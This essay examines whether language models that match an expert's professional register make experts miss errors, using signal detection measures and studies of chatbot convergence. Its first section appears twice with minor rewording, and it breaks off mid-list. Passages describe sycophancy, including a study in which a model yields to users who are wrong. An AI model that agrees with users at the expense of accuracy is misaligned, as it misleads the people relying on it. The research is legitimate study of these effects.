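# Register matching and error detection: do experts miss more mistakes when a language model writes like a colleague?

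## What register matching is and how error detection is measured

A register is the vocabulary, sentence forms and conventions typical of a setting or profession. Cardiologists writing to each other use one register, and people who write leaflets for heart patients use another. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in both. They often answer in the register that the user writes in or claims as their own, which is called register matching.

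People also adapt their language to the person they are talking to, largely without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. Its measurable part is linguistic convergence, in which one speaker's wording becomes more like the other's. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that ChatGPT converged on its users far more than they did on it in the conversations studied.

Language models also make mistakes. People with medical training are best placed to catch a mistake in a medical answer, and they are the ones who get answers in medical language. The question is whether that language makes such domain experts less likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

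### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis that it does is a chain of four links, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Models match the register of an expert user.
2. The expert finds the matched text easier to read, or it sounds like a colleague.
3. That ease or familiarity lowers the expert's scrutiny.
4. The loss of scrutiny outweighs the protection that the expert's own knowledge gives.

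Jargon's reputation for being hard comes from outsiders, so it doesn't contradict the claim about easier reading. *Don’t dumb it down*, a study of jargon in COVID-19 communication, ties the difficulty to topics outside the reader's expertise. Hospital nurses interviewed for *Who understands and how?* reported no trouble with the specialised terms in pharmacists' instructions, and some thought the explanations of terms were unnecessary. In *PoTeC*, a German eye-tracking study of biology and physics students, readers generally answered comprehension questions better when the text came from their own field. These findings make it plausible that specialists can read professional language with little effort. The hypothesis needs stronger evidence, because none of these studies compares how the same expert reads a technical and a plain wording of the same content.

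Processing fluency is how easy or difficult it feels to take in new information. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) reviews evidence that people treat this feeling as a clue, so what reads easily seems more familiar and more likely to be true. It also presents the argument that ease can have the opposite effect, because it can make readers feel competent, and readers who feel competent may check more carefully. In the paper's own experiment, 1,019 online participants told true from false statements about equally well after an easy warm-up task and after a hard one. This is weak evidence about register because the experiment varied the difficulty of the warm-up task, not the wording of the statements. Experiments on the "Moses illusion", which use questions with a false premise, come closer to testing register.

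Text can also produce the same result by sounding like a colleague, even if it is hard to read. A dense technical paragraph can be slow to read and still seem to be written by a member of the profession. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* describes jargon as a way of bringing an audience into a "club" of expert users, and a reader might well give the text some of the trust that members give each other.

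Either route could contribute to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the available evidence against the advice, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. For a specialist, much of that evidence is their own knowledge. Matched register would most naturally lead to the weak form, because the text reads smoothly and the specialist never stops to compare it with what they know. But trials in which doctors were given wrong advice show that people also over-rely on machines whose wording nobody has adjusted. We therefore can't learn anything about register from a finding that experts miss errors in machine advice unless the experimenters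 varied the register.

The rival hypothesis is that precise technical wording makes errors easier for an expert to see. Specialists use jargon as shorthand for complex ideas, and a precise term commits the writer to a more specific claim than a vague paraphrase does, which gives another specialist more to check. Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps protect readers from errors. *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* reports two experiments in which false statements affected the judgments of only the most knowledgeable evaluators. Specific details swayed the others whether or not the details were true. The evaluators were judging other people's knowledge, though, and nobody had rewritten the statements in a plainer register.

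### One error in two wordings

Suppose a model advises a doctor to "start spironolactone to correct the hyperkalaemia". In plain language, the advice is to give a drug that raises potassium to a patient whose blood potassium is already too high. Even a layperson can see the error in the plain version, but the technical version looks like an ordinary line in a medical note, so a tired doctor could miss it.

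This example illustrates the hypothesis but does not prove it. Most doctors know what spironolactone does to potassium and may see at once that the two technical words conflict. The plain version also changes more than the register, because it states what the drug does, while the technical version relies on the reader to know it. A layperson is about as likely to miss the error in a different plain version, "start the water tablet spironolactone to bring down the high potassium", as in the technical one. If the writer recommends only "a water tablet", even an expert can't see the error, because several other water tablets do lower potassium. The expert needs the drug's name to object here, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

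So an experiment on register has to keep several other things constant, including the level of detail. Adding a dose and a date for the next blood test would make the advice more specific without making it more or less technical. Specificity impresses people by itself. In the experiments on judging knowledge, evaluators at every level of knowledge favoured the more specific speakers. If the technical version of a text is also more detailed, researchers can't tell which difference affected the reader.

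Framing also differs from register. It is the assumptions and emphasis in how a question or answer is worded. "The potassium is only slightly raised, so spironolactone remains an option" and "the potassium is already above the normal range, so spironolactone carries a risk" are both in a doctor's register, but the first encourages prescribing the drug and the second discourages it.

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. If the doctor had asked which dose of spironolactone would bring the potassium down, and the model had supplied a dose, the error would have come from accepting the question's false premise. Sycophancy adds errors to an answer, whereas register matching, if the hypothesis is right, changes how many errors the expert finds without changing how many there are. The two may occur together in practice, because a user who writes like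 a specialist gives the model both a style to copy and an opinion to defer to.

### Why counting missed errors is not enough

Suppose a specialist reads 100 statements and flags those that seem wrong. Twenty contain planted errors, which are mistakes the experimenters inserted to see whether readers catch them. The specialist catches 14 of the 20 in plain text but only 11 in matched text. Whether the matched register made this reader worse at spotting errors also depends on how many of the 80 correct statements the specialist flagged in each case.

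| Invented reader | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Matched text, reader more trusting | 11 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.0375 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Matched text, reader less able | 11 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.58 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong statements that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct statements that the reader flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, uses these two rates to measure the reader's ability to tell wrong statements from correct ones separately from their readiness to flag a statement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory for people who check the output of AI systems.

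The theory assumes that every statement arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong statements arouse more on average, but there is overlap: some correct statements look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reader objects whenever the suspicion passes a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong statements arouse and the average for correct ones. The criterion, c, describes where the reader has put the cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

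d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the plain text, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of 1.81, and halving their sum and reversing its sign gives a c of 0.38. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell wrong statements from correct ones. A positive c means that the reader tends to let statements pass.

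With the matched text, the hit rate falls to 0.55. If false alarms also fall, from 8 to 3, d′ hardly changes and c more than doubles. The reader has become more trusting and objects less often to both correct and incorrect statements, but can tell them apart about as well as before. If false alarms stay at 8, d′ falls to 1.41. The reader then challenges correct statements as often as before, but is worse at telling them from incorrect ones. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

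The less able reader's c has also risen, from 0.38 to 0.58, even though the reader's cut-off has not moved relative to the correct statements. This is because c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages, and that midpoint shifts when wrong statements become less suspicious. If d′ had fallen to 1.41 and c had stayed at 0.38, the reader would have caught 12 or 13 errors and raised about 11 false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe this pattern for a loss of ability, in which hits go down and false alarms go up, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. A rise in c is therefore good evidence of greater trust only when d′ has stayed roughly the same.

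The share of correct judgments is no better a guide than the hit rate. The specialist judges 86 of the 100 statements correctly in plain text. In matched text, the specialist judges 88 correctly if they become more trusting and 83 if they become less able. The more trusting reader gets the highest score despite missing nine errors, compared with six in plain text.

Research on sycophancy, in which the language model decides whether to accept a claim, offers an example of the criterion moving while d′ stays the same. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave way to users who were right and to users who were wrong. When users invoked authority, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to 5% of users who were wrong and 56% of those who were right. When users persisted, the figures were 21% and 83%. The model was about four times as likely to accept a false claim when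 users persisted, but its d′ was 1.72 in both cases, so its ability to recognise false claims had not changed.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar effect in human users. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations made participants more willing to say the theme was there, but d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but knowledge made no difference to c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. The result is relevant to whether knowledge outweighs a loss of scrutiny, but I would not give it much weight for doctors or lawyers, since the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles.

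## What register matching is and how error detection is measured

A register is the vocabulary, sentence forms and conventions typical of a setting or profession. Cardiologists use one register when they write to each other, and people who write leaflets for heart patients use another. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in both. They often answer in the register that the user writes in or claims as their own, which is called register matching. For example, a cardiologist who asks a question in technical terms tends to get a technical answer.

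People also adapt their language to the person they are talking to, largely without noticing, which linguists call accommodation. The measurable part is linguistic convergence, in which one speaker's wording becomes more like the other's. In the conversations Blevins (2026) analysed in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, ChatGPT converged on its users far more than they converged on it.

Language models also make mistakes. People with medical training are best placed to catch a mistake in a medical answer, but they are also the ones who get their answers in medical language. The question is whether that language makes these domain experts less likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

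### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis that it does is a chain of four links, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Models match the register of an expert user.
2. The expert finds the matched text easier to read, or it sounds like a colleague.
3. That ease or familiarity lowers the expert's scrutiny.
4. The loss of scrutiny outweighs the protection that the expert's own knowledge gives.

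The claim about easier reading is compatible with jargon's reputation for being hard, because that reputation comes from outsiders. *Don't dumb it down*, a study of jargon in COVID-19 communication, links the difficulty to topics outside the reader's own expertise. The hospital nurses in *Who understands and how?*, an interview study, reported no trouble with the specialised terms in pharmacists' instructions, and some thought explanations of the terms were unnecessary. In *PoTeC*, a German eye-tracking study of biology and physics students, readers generally answered comprehension questions better when the text came from their own field. None of these studies had the same expert read a technical and a plain wording of the same content. Together they make it plausible that specialists read professional language with little effort, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis needs.

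*Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) defines processing fluency as how easy or difficult it feels to take in new information. It reviews evidence that people take ease as a sign that information is familiar and likely to be true. It also presents an argument for the opposite effect, that ease can make readers feel competent and so may lead them to check more carefully. In the paper's experiment, 1,019 online participants told true from false statements about equally well after an easy warm-up task and after a hard one. This is weak evidence about register, because the ease came from the earlier task and not from the wording of the statements. Experiments on the "Moses illusion", in which people fail to notice a false premise in a question, come closer to testing the effect of register.

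Sounding like a colleague leads to the same result in a different way. A dense technical paragraph can be slow to read and still sound like it was written by someone in the profession. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* describes jargon as a way of bringing an audience into a "club" of expert users, and a reader might well give the text some of the trust that members give each other.

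Either route could increase automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the available evidence against the advice, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. For a specialist, much of that evidence is their own knowledge. Matched register would most likely contribute to the weak form, because the text reads smoothly and the specialist never stops to compare it with what they know. But trials that gave doctors wrong advice show that people also over-rely on machines whose wording nobody has adjusted. A finding that experts miss errors in machine advice is therefore evidence about register only if the experimenters varied the register.

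The rival hypothesis is that precise technical wording makes errors easier for an expert to see. Specialists use jargon as shorthand for complex ideas, and a precise term commits the writer to a more specific claim than a vague paraphrase does, which gives another specialist more to check. Some evidence suggests that knowledge protects readers in this way. In the two experiments in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, participants judged how much a speaker knew, and only the most knowledgeable participants took into account whether the speaker's statements were true. However, the participants were judging other people, and the experiments did not include versions of the statements rewritten in a plainer register.

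### One error in two wordings

Suppose a model advises a doctor to "start spironolactone to correct the hyperkalaemia". Hyperkalaemia means too much potassium in the blood, and spironolactone is a drug that raises it. In plain language, the advice is to "give a drug that raises potassium to a patient whose potassium is already too high". Even a layperson could spot the error in the plain version, but the technical version looks like an ordinary line in a medical note, so a tired doctor could miss the same error there.

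This example illustrates the hypothesis but does not prove it. Most doctors know what spironolactone does to potassium, so they may notice immediately that the two technical words conflict. The plain version also changes more than the register, because it states what the drug does, while the technical version relies on the reader to know. A layperson would be about as likely to miss the error in a different plain version, "start the water tablet spironolactone to bring down the high potassium", as in the technical one. If the writer recommends only "a water tablet" without naming the drug, no reader can detect the error, since several other water tablets do lower potassium. An expert needs the exact term to object here, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

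So an experiment on register has to keep several other things constant, including the level of detail. Adding a dose and a date for the next blood test would make the advice more specific without making it more or less technical. Specificity also impresses people by itself. In the experiments on judging what others know, participants at every level of knowledge favoured the more specific speakers. If the technical version of a text is also more detailed, researchers can't tell which difference affected the reader.

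Framing, meaning the assumptions and emphasis in how someone puts a question or answer, also differs from register. "The potassium is only slightly raised, so spironolactone remains an option" and "the potassium is already above the normal range, so spironolactone carries a risk" are both in a doctor's register, but the first encourages the reader to use the drug and the second discourages it.

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. If the doctor had asked which dose of spironolactone would bring the potassium down, and the model had supplied one, the error would have come from accepting the question's false premise. Sycophancy adds errors to an answer, whereas register matching, if the hypothesis is right, changes only how many of the errors the expert finds. The two may occur together, because a user who writes like a specialist gives the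 model both a style to copy and an opinion to defer to.

### Why counting missed errors is not enough

In a hypothetical test, a specialist reads 100 statements and flags those that seem wrong. Twenty of the 100 contain planted errors, which are mistakes the experimenters put in to see whether readers catch them. The specialist catches 14 of the 20 in plain text but only 11 in matched text. Whether the matched register made the specialist worse at spotting errors also depends on how many of the 80 correct statements the specialist flagged in each version.

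| Invented reader | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Matched text, reader more trusting | 11 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.0375 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Matched text, reader less able | 11 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.58 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong statements that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct statements that the reader flags. Signal detection theory uses these two rates to measure separately how well the reader tells wrong statements from correct ones and how readily the reader flags any statement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check the output of AI systems.

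The theory assumes that every statement arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong statements arouse more on average, but there is overlap: some correct statements look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reader objects whenever the suspicion passes a cut-off. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong statements arouse and the average for correct ones. The criterion, c, describes where the reader has put the cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

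d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the plain text, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of 1.81, and minus half their sum gives a c of 0.38. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell wrong statements from correct ones. A positive c means that the reader leans towards accepting statements as correct.

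Now take the matched text. If false alarms drop from 8 to 3 along with the hits, d′ hardly moves and c more than doubles. The reader has grown more trusting but no less able, and objects less often to everything, right or wrong. If false alarms stay at 8, d′ falls to 1.41. The reader is as quick as before to challenge a correct statement, but the wrong ones no longer stand out as much. The hit rate is 0.55 either way, which is why a hit rate alone cannot separate the two. (The rival hypothesis predicts a rise in d′. Catching 17 errors with 8 false alarms, for instance, would put it at 2.32.)

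The less able reader's c has also risen, from 0.38 to 0.58, even though the reader's cut-off has not moved relative to the correct statements. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which shifts when wrong statements become less suspicious. If d′ had fallen to 1.41 with c still at 0.38, the reader would have caught 12 or 13 errors and raised about 11 false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes this pattern, in which a loss of ability lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. A rise in c is good evidence of greater trust only when d′ has stayed roughly the same.

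The share of correct judgments is no better a guide than the hit rate. The specialist judges 86 of the 100 statements correctly in plain text. In matched text, the specialist judges 88 correctly if matching makes them more trusting, and 83 if it makes them less able to tell errors from correct statements. The more trusting reader has the highest score but misses nine errors, compared with six in plain text.

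In research on sycophancy, where the language model decides whether to accept a claim, the criterion can shift while d′ stays the same. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave way to users who were right and to users who were wrong. When users invoked authority, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way in 5% of the cases where the user was wrong and 56% of those where the user was right. When users persisted, the figures were 21% and 83%. The model's d′ was 1.72 under both kinds of pressure, so it was four times as likely to accept a false claim when users persisted, even though its ability to recognise one had not changed.

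Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar effect in human users in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations made participants more willing to say that the theme was present, but d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. This is weak evidence about doctors or lawyers, because the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles.

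The right remedy depends on which of the two measures has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a change in criterion. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead. Wixted (2026) notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that instructions and incentives can change a criterion. A warning about a model's error rate might therefore be enough for a specialist who has grown too trusting, but a specialist to whom the errors no longer look wrong would probably need a different text.

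More trust is not always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a model of advice-taking in which accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. A specialist who objects less often to an AI that is nearly always right may lose little accuracy on average, though in medicine one missed error can do more harm than many needless objections.

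An experiment therefore has to show readers correct statements as well as wrong ones, though Wixted finds it surprisingly common for researchers to test only one kind. Readers also need to raise some false alarms. If they never object to correct statements, greater trust cannot lower their false alarm rate, so its effect looks the same as a reduced ability to detect errors. The experiment needs more than one reader, because with 20 errors and 80 correct statements, the standard error of a single reader's d′ is about 0.35, nearly as large as the drop from 1.81 to 1.41. Finally, d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct statements. Fort and Shulman found a correlation of −0.61 between their measures of discrimination and bias, which they took as a sign that their data broke this assumption.

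The sign of c also depends on what counts as a "yes". For the invented specialist, a "yes" means "this is wrong", so a trusting reader has a positive c. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting the advice as a "yes", so a person who readily accepts advice has a negative c.

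## ChatGPT conversations: how far models take over their users' words

The hypothesis first requires that models match the register of an expert user. The best evidence from real conversations concerns single words, such as whether a reply is more likely to contain "file" if the user has written "file". Blevins measured this in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 at the time, so the results describe an early generation of chatbots. The sample contains up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese), each two to ten exchanges long.

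### The convergence score

The score for a feature, such as the noun "file", is the difference between two probabilities:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | user's message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose 10 of 100 user messages contain "file", and 6 of the 10 replies to those messages contain it too. Across all 100 exchanges, 12 replies contain the word. The score is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. A score of zero means that the user's wording made no difference. Subtracting the second term corrects for how often the model uses the word overall, so a model that wrote "file" in every reply would also score zero. Swapping the speakers gives a separate score for how far users adopt ChatGPT's words.

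Blevins calculated the score for the 100 most frequent nouns in each language and for nine classes of function words, the grammatical words that people choose largely without thinking. Two sets of English conversations between people provide a comparison. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues, and the Ubuntu corpus contains technical support chats for users of the Ubuntu operating system.

| English conversations | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users | DailyDialog | Ubuntu |
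|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.10 |
| Function words (average) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.02 |
| Negations only | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| Prepositions only | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.02 |

ChatGPT's noun score was about three times its users', and its average score for function words was about twice theirs. The gap appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's noun scores ranged from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users never scored above 0.144. Users took over ChatGPT's words at roughly the same rate as people take over each other's.

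Negations supply about a third of the function-word average. Without them, ChatGPT's average falls to 0.050 and the users' to 0.029. The people in DailyDialog also converged more than ChatGPT did on four of the nine classes: articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. Length may explain this, because long replies contain almost every class of function word whatever the user wrote, and the score can't exceed the share of replies that lack the feature. If 95% of replies contain an article anyway, the highest possible score for articles is 0.05. By Blevins's totals, WildChat exchanges average about 430 words and punctuation marks, compared with 40 for Ubuntu and 28 for DailyDialog. ChatGPT may therefore adapt its function words more than these scores suggest.

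### Topic and length in the noun score

For nouns, length has the opposite effect. Suppose each sentence in an answer about printers has a 20% chance of containing the word "printer". A two-sentence answer then has a 36% chance of containing it, and a 20-sentence answer has a 99% chance. Answers on other topics hardly ever mention printers, however long they are. The longer answers would therefore get a much higher convergence score, even though their writer was no more inclined to repeat the user's word.

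The other difficulty is that a shared topic leads to shared words. Someone who asks how to recover a deleted file will get an answer about files, even from a model that doesn't adapt its style to the user. To limit this problem, Blevins counted, in most of the languages, only nouns that have a synonym in the dictionary database WordNet, so that each noun would represent a choice. But a listed synonym doesn't always fit the context, and there are few alternatives to the word "file" in an answer about computer files.

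The Ubuntu conversations partly weaken the objection. A helper who responds to a question about a disk partition also has to discuss partitions, yet the noun score there was only about 0.10. The comparison is still uneven, because people in a chat room write short messages and can often replace the noun with "it". They are also all discussing the same operating system, so words such as "file" and "driver" turn up in many replies regardless of the question. This raises the second term of the formula and lowers the score. WildChat covers many topics, so a noun in the user's message is a much better predictor of which nouns the reply will need. Real copying probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.442 and 0.10, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

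### Models in a human speaker's place

Another experiment comes closer to holding topic and length constant. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) gave sixteen language models existing dialogues between two people, taken from DailyDialog, film scripts and interviews on the American radio network NPR. After seeing at least five turns, each model wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on, with at most 40 tokens (words or parts of words) per line. The researchers could then compare each model's line with the human one at the same point.

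The sixteen models came from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. The other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, also trained to follow requests, as chatbots are. Each model was compared with the human speakers on three sets of dialogues, for a total of 48 comparisons.

One of the measures was token novelty, the share of words in a line that the other speaker had not just used. In 79.2% of the comparisons, the model reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the person had. In the everyday dialogues, for example, about 24% of a human speaker's words had appeared in the previous turn, compared with 31% to 34% for the pretrained models. A line taken at random from another conversation shared 21% of its words with the previous turn, so common words account for much of the human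 figure.

That 79.2% is 38 of 48 comparisons. Pretrained models overshot the human speakers in all 24 of their comparisons, and instruction-tuned models did so in 14 of 24. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight tuned models reused fewer of the other speaker's words than the humans did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to stay consistent with the preceding text, while instruction tuning encourages it to add new information.

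The models also matched the length of the previous turn more closely than the human speakers did in 62.5% of comparisons. This figure deserves less weight because the paper lists the same sixteen length scores, to five decimal places, for both the film scripts and the radio interviews. This looks like a copying error, which would leave the result for one of the two sets unknown.

Proper nouns were the exception to the effect of tuning. In the everyday dialogues and film scripts, the tuned models repeated names from the previous turn two to five times as often as the human speakers, while the pretrained models stayed close to the human rate. In the radio interviews, where people repeated names far more often, the tuned models did not exceed the human rate.

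This exception helps reconcile the experiment with the WildChat result. ChatGPT is instruction-tuned, so we might expect it to converge less, yet its noun score was very high. Names and common nouns both identify what the conversation is about, and a tuned model seems to keep using them. The two measures also differ, because token novelty rises with every new word in the reply, whereas the WildChat score records only whether the user's noun appears. A chatbot that repeats the user's main nouns and then adds several paragraphs of new material will look highly convergent on the WildChat score and much less so on token novelty.

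### Changes over the course of a conversation

Matching in WildChat showed no general tendency to build up over a conversation. If it took many turns to build up, it would matter little to a specialist who asks only one question. Blevins fitted 32 trends, one for each combination of language, speaker and word type. Ten were statistically significant, of which four rose and six fell. For instance, ChatGPT's noun score rose by about 0.008 per turn in English and fell by 0.053 per turn in Chinese.

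Two speakers can grow more alike even if the score stays steady, because small adjustments at every turn can accumulate. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that this happened with sentence structure, which is also part of register. They gave 17 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o different instructions on how to write and paired them to talk about what makes a day good. For each grammatical structure in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, and then whether a speaker in an unrelated conversation had.

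For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within the same conversation (regression coefficient 0.198), compared with about 26% higher in human telephone calls (0.228). Every conversation between the models had the same topic, so topic cannot explain the result. In a further 506 conversations between one pair, the models' sentence structures gradually became more similar, with the largest change near the start. Both speakers were models, so the experiment can't show how either would have responded to a person.

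Evidence on conversations with people is harder to interpret. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, analysed 8,011 conversations that people from 75 countries had with models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They tested whether one side's earlier wording helped predict the other's later wording, and found that models adapted to users more often than the reverse, which agrees with Blevins. They also report that 59% of 98 style features converged more strongly as conversations went on. However, they counted a feature as converging if its trend was stronger than the overall trend. Some features would pass that test even if the two styles were drifting apart, so the 59% is weak evidence that similarity increased.

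*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports convergence in meaning at about 77% and divergence in language at about 57%. People and chatbots mostly came to talk about the same things, but their writing styles often moved apart. This may not conflict with the high noun score that Blevins found in Chinese. A chatbot can pick up the nouns in each message and still write longer, more formal sentences than its user, and the gap in style can widen if the user's messages get shorter. The result counts against treating shared vocabulary as a sign of shared register.

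### Chatbots of 2025 and 2026

More recent measurements avoid most of the topic problem. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the same requests in several kinds of English, including informal, formal and British-spelled versions, and compared the replies with those to a standard American English version. They ignored quotations and any run of four or more words that a reply shared with the request, so copying such a phrase did not count as matching the user's English, though repeating a single word still could.

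Their convergence ratio is the difference between the replies divided by the difference between the requests. If the British version of a request has five more British spellings per 100 words than the American version, and its reply has one more per 100 words than the American version's reply, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do.

In October 2026 the researchers sent 100 requests in each version to five public chatbots: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.3-chat and Kimi-K2.5. The ratio for informal English was between 0.012 and 0.053, so the chatbots answered casual users in almost the same English they used with everyone else. British spelling carried over more often, with ratios between 0.089 and 0.207.

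These low figures show that, with the content held constant, a user's casual style had little effect on these five chatbots. They do not show that chatbots have stopped copying their users since 2023. The two versions of a request contain mostly the same nouns, so a chatbot that repeated every one of them would do so in both replies, and the repetition would cancel out. That chatbot could score very high on Blevins's measure of nouns and close to zero on this one.

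Kou and colleagues also traced how this default arises, using open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. For one of them, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for informal English fell from 0.413 before chatbot training to 0.009 after the stage in which it learned from preferences between pairs of replies. The ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 to 0.058. This agrees with the finding from the replaced dialogues that tuned models converge less than pretrained ones.

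When requests were in formal English, however, replies continued to move towards them at every stage, and the ratio for OLMo-2-7B after preference training was still 0.141. This matters more for specialists than the result for casual English, since a doctor's or lawyer's professional writing is usually closer to the formal version. OLMo-2-7B is an open model, though, and commercial chatbots might behave differently.

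There is another hint that training may favour professional language. In all ten open model families, after an adjustment for how likely each reply already was, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. If prestige explains this, models might match the language of a respected profession more readily than slang. Kou and colleagues warn against this reading because the favoured varieties differed from standard American English mainly in spelling, while the others differed in grammar and vocabulary. Either prestige or the type of linguistic difference could have produced the pattern.

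### From shared words to professional register

A model may answer a specialist formally because it writes that way by default. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the language that models produce for different settings, such as school, news and video blogs. When given no setting, the models wrote about as formally as they did for news and school. One sign of formality was vocabulary of Latin origin, which is common in academic and professional writing. A cardiologist and a patient who ask the same question might therefore both receive a professional-sounding answer. The formal ratio of 0.141 avoids this problem because it measures only the formality that a formal request adds to the model's usual style.

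Professional vocabulary is the largest gap in the evidence. People in every profession use function words such as "the" and "not", and Blevins's English nouns are mostly everyday or computing words, such as "time", "code", "customer" and "strategy". The Chinese list comes closer, with words for diabetes, high blood pressure and semiconductors, but these are the ordinary names for their subjects, and an answer about diabetes could hardly avoid the word. None of these studies compared experts with other users. A direct test would ask the same question once about a "myocardial infarction" and once about a "heart attack", and count how often each term appears in the replies. This count would not show whether the answers also differ in level or content.

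Models can change professional vocabulary on request. In *Research Borderlands* (2025), researchers asked several models to adapt texts from one research community for another. The models nearly always moved the vocabulary towards the new community's by removing old jargon, adding new jargon or both. Their other changes went in the same direction whichever community they were writing for. For example, they shortened introductions even for communities that prefer long ones. If models do the same when they pick up a specialist's vocabulary unprompted, their answers will contain the right terms but depart from the profession's other conventions, and a specialist might notice.

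## Answers to expert users: what models change in level, facts and agreement

Besides adapting its vocabulary to a specialist, a model can pitch the answer at a higher level, leave out the basics, or go along with the specialist's opinion. These changes matter to the hypothesis because they can affect how many errors an answer contains and how easy those errors are to spot, even if the register stays the same.

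### The level of Copilot's answers

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, analysed 25,033 English conversations that people had with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot in June 2024, on subjects from creative writing and programming to biology. They had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, give each conversation three labels on a five-point scale from novice to expert:

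- User expertise is how much the user seems to know, judging by the user's messages alone.
- Agent expertise is how much Copilot seems to know, judging by its replies alone.
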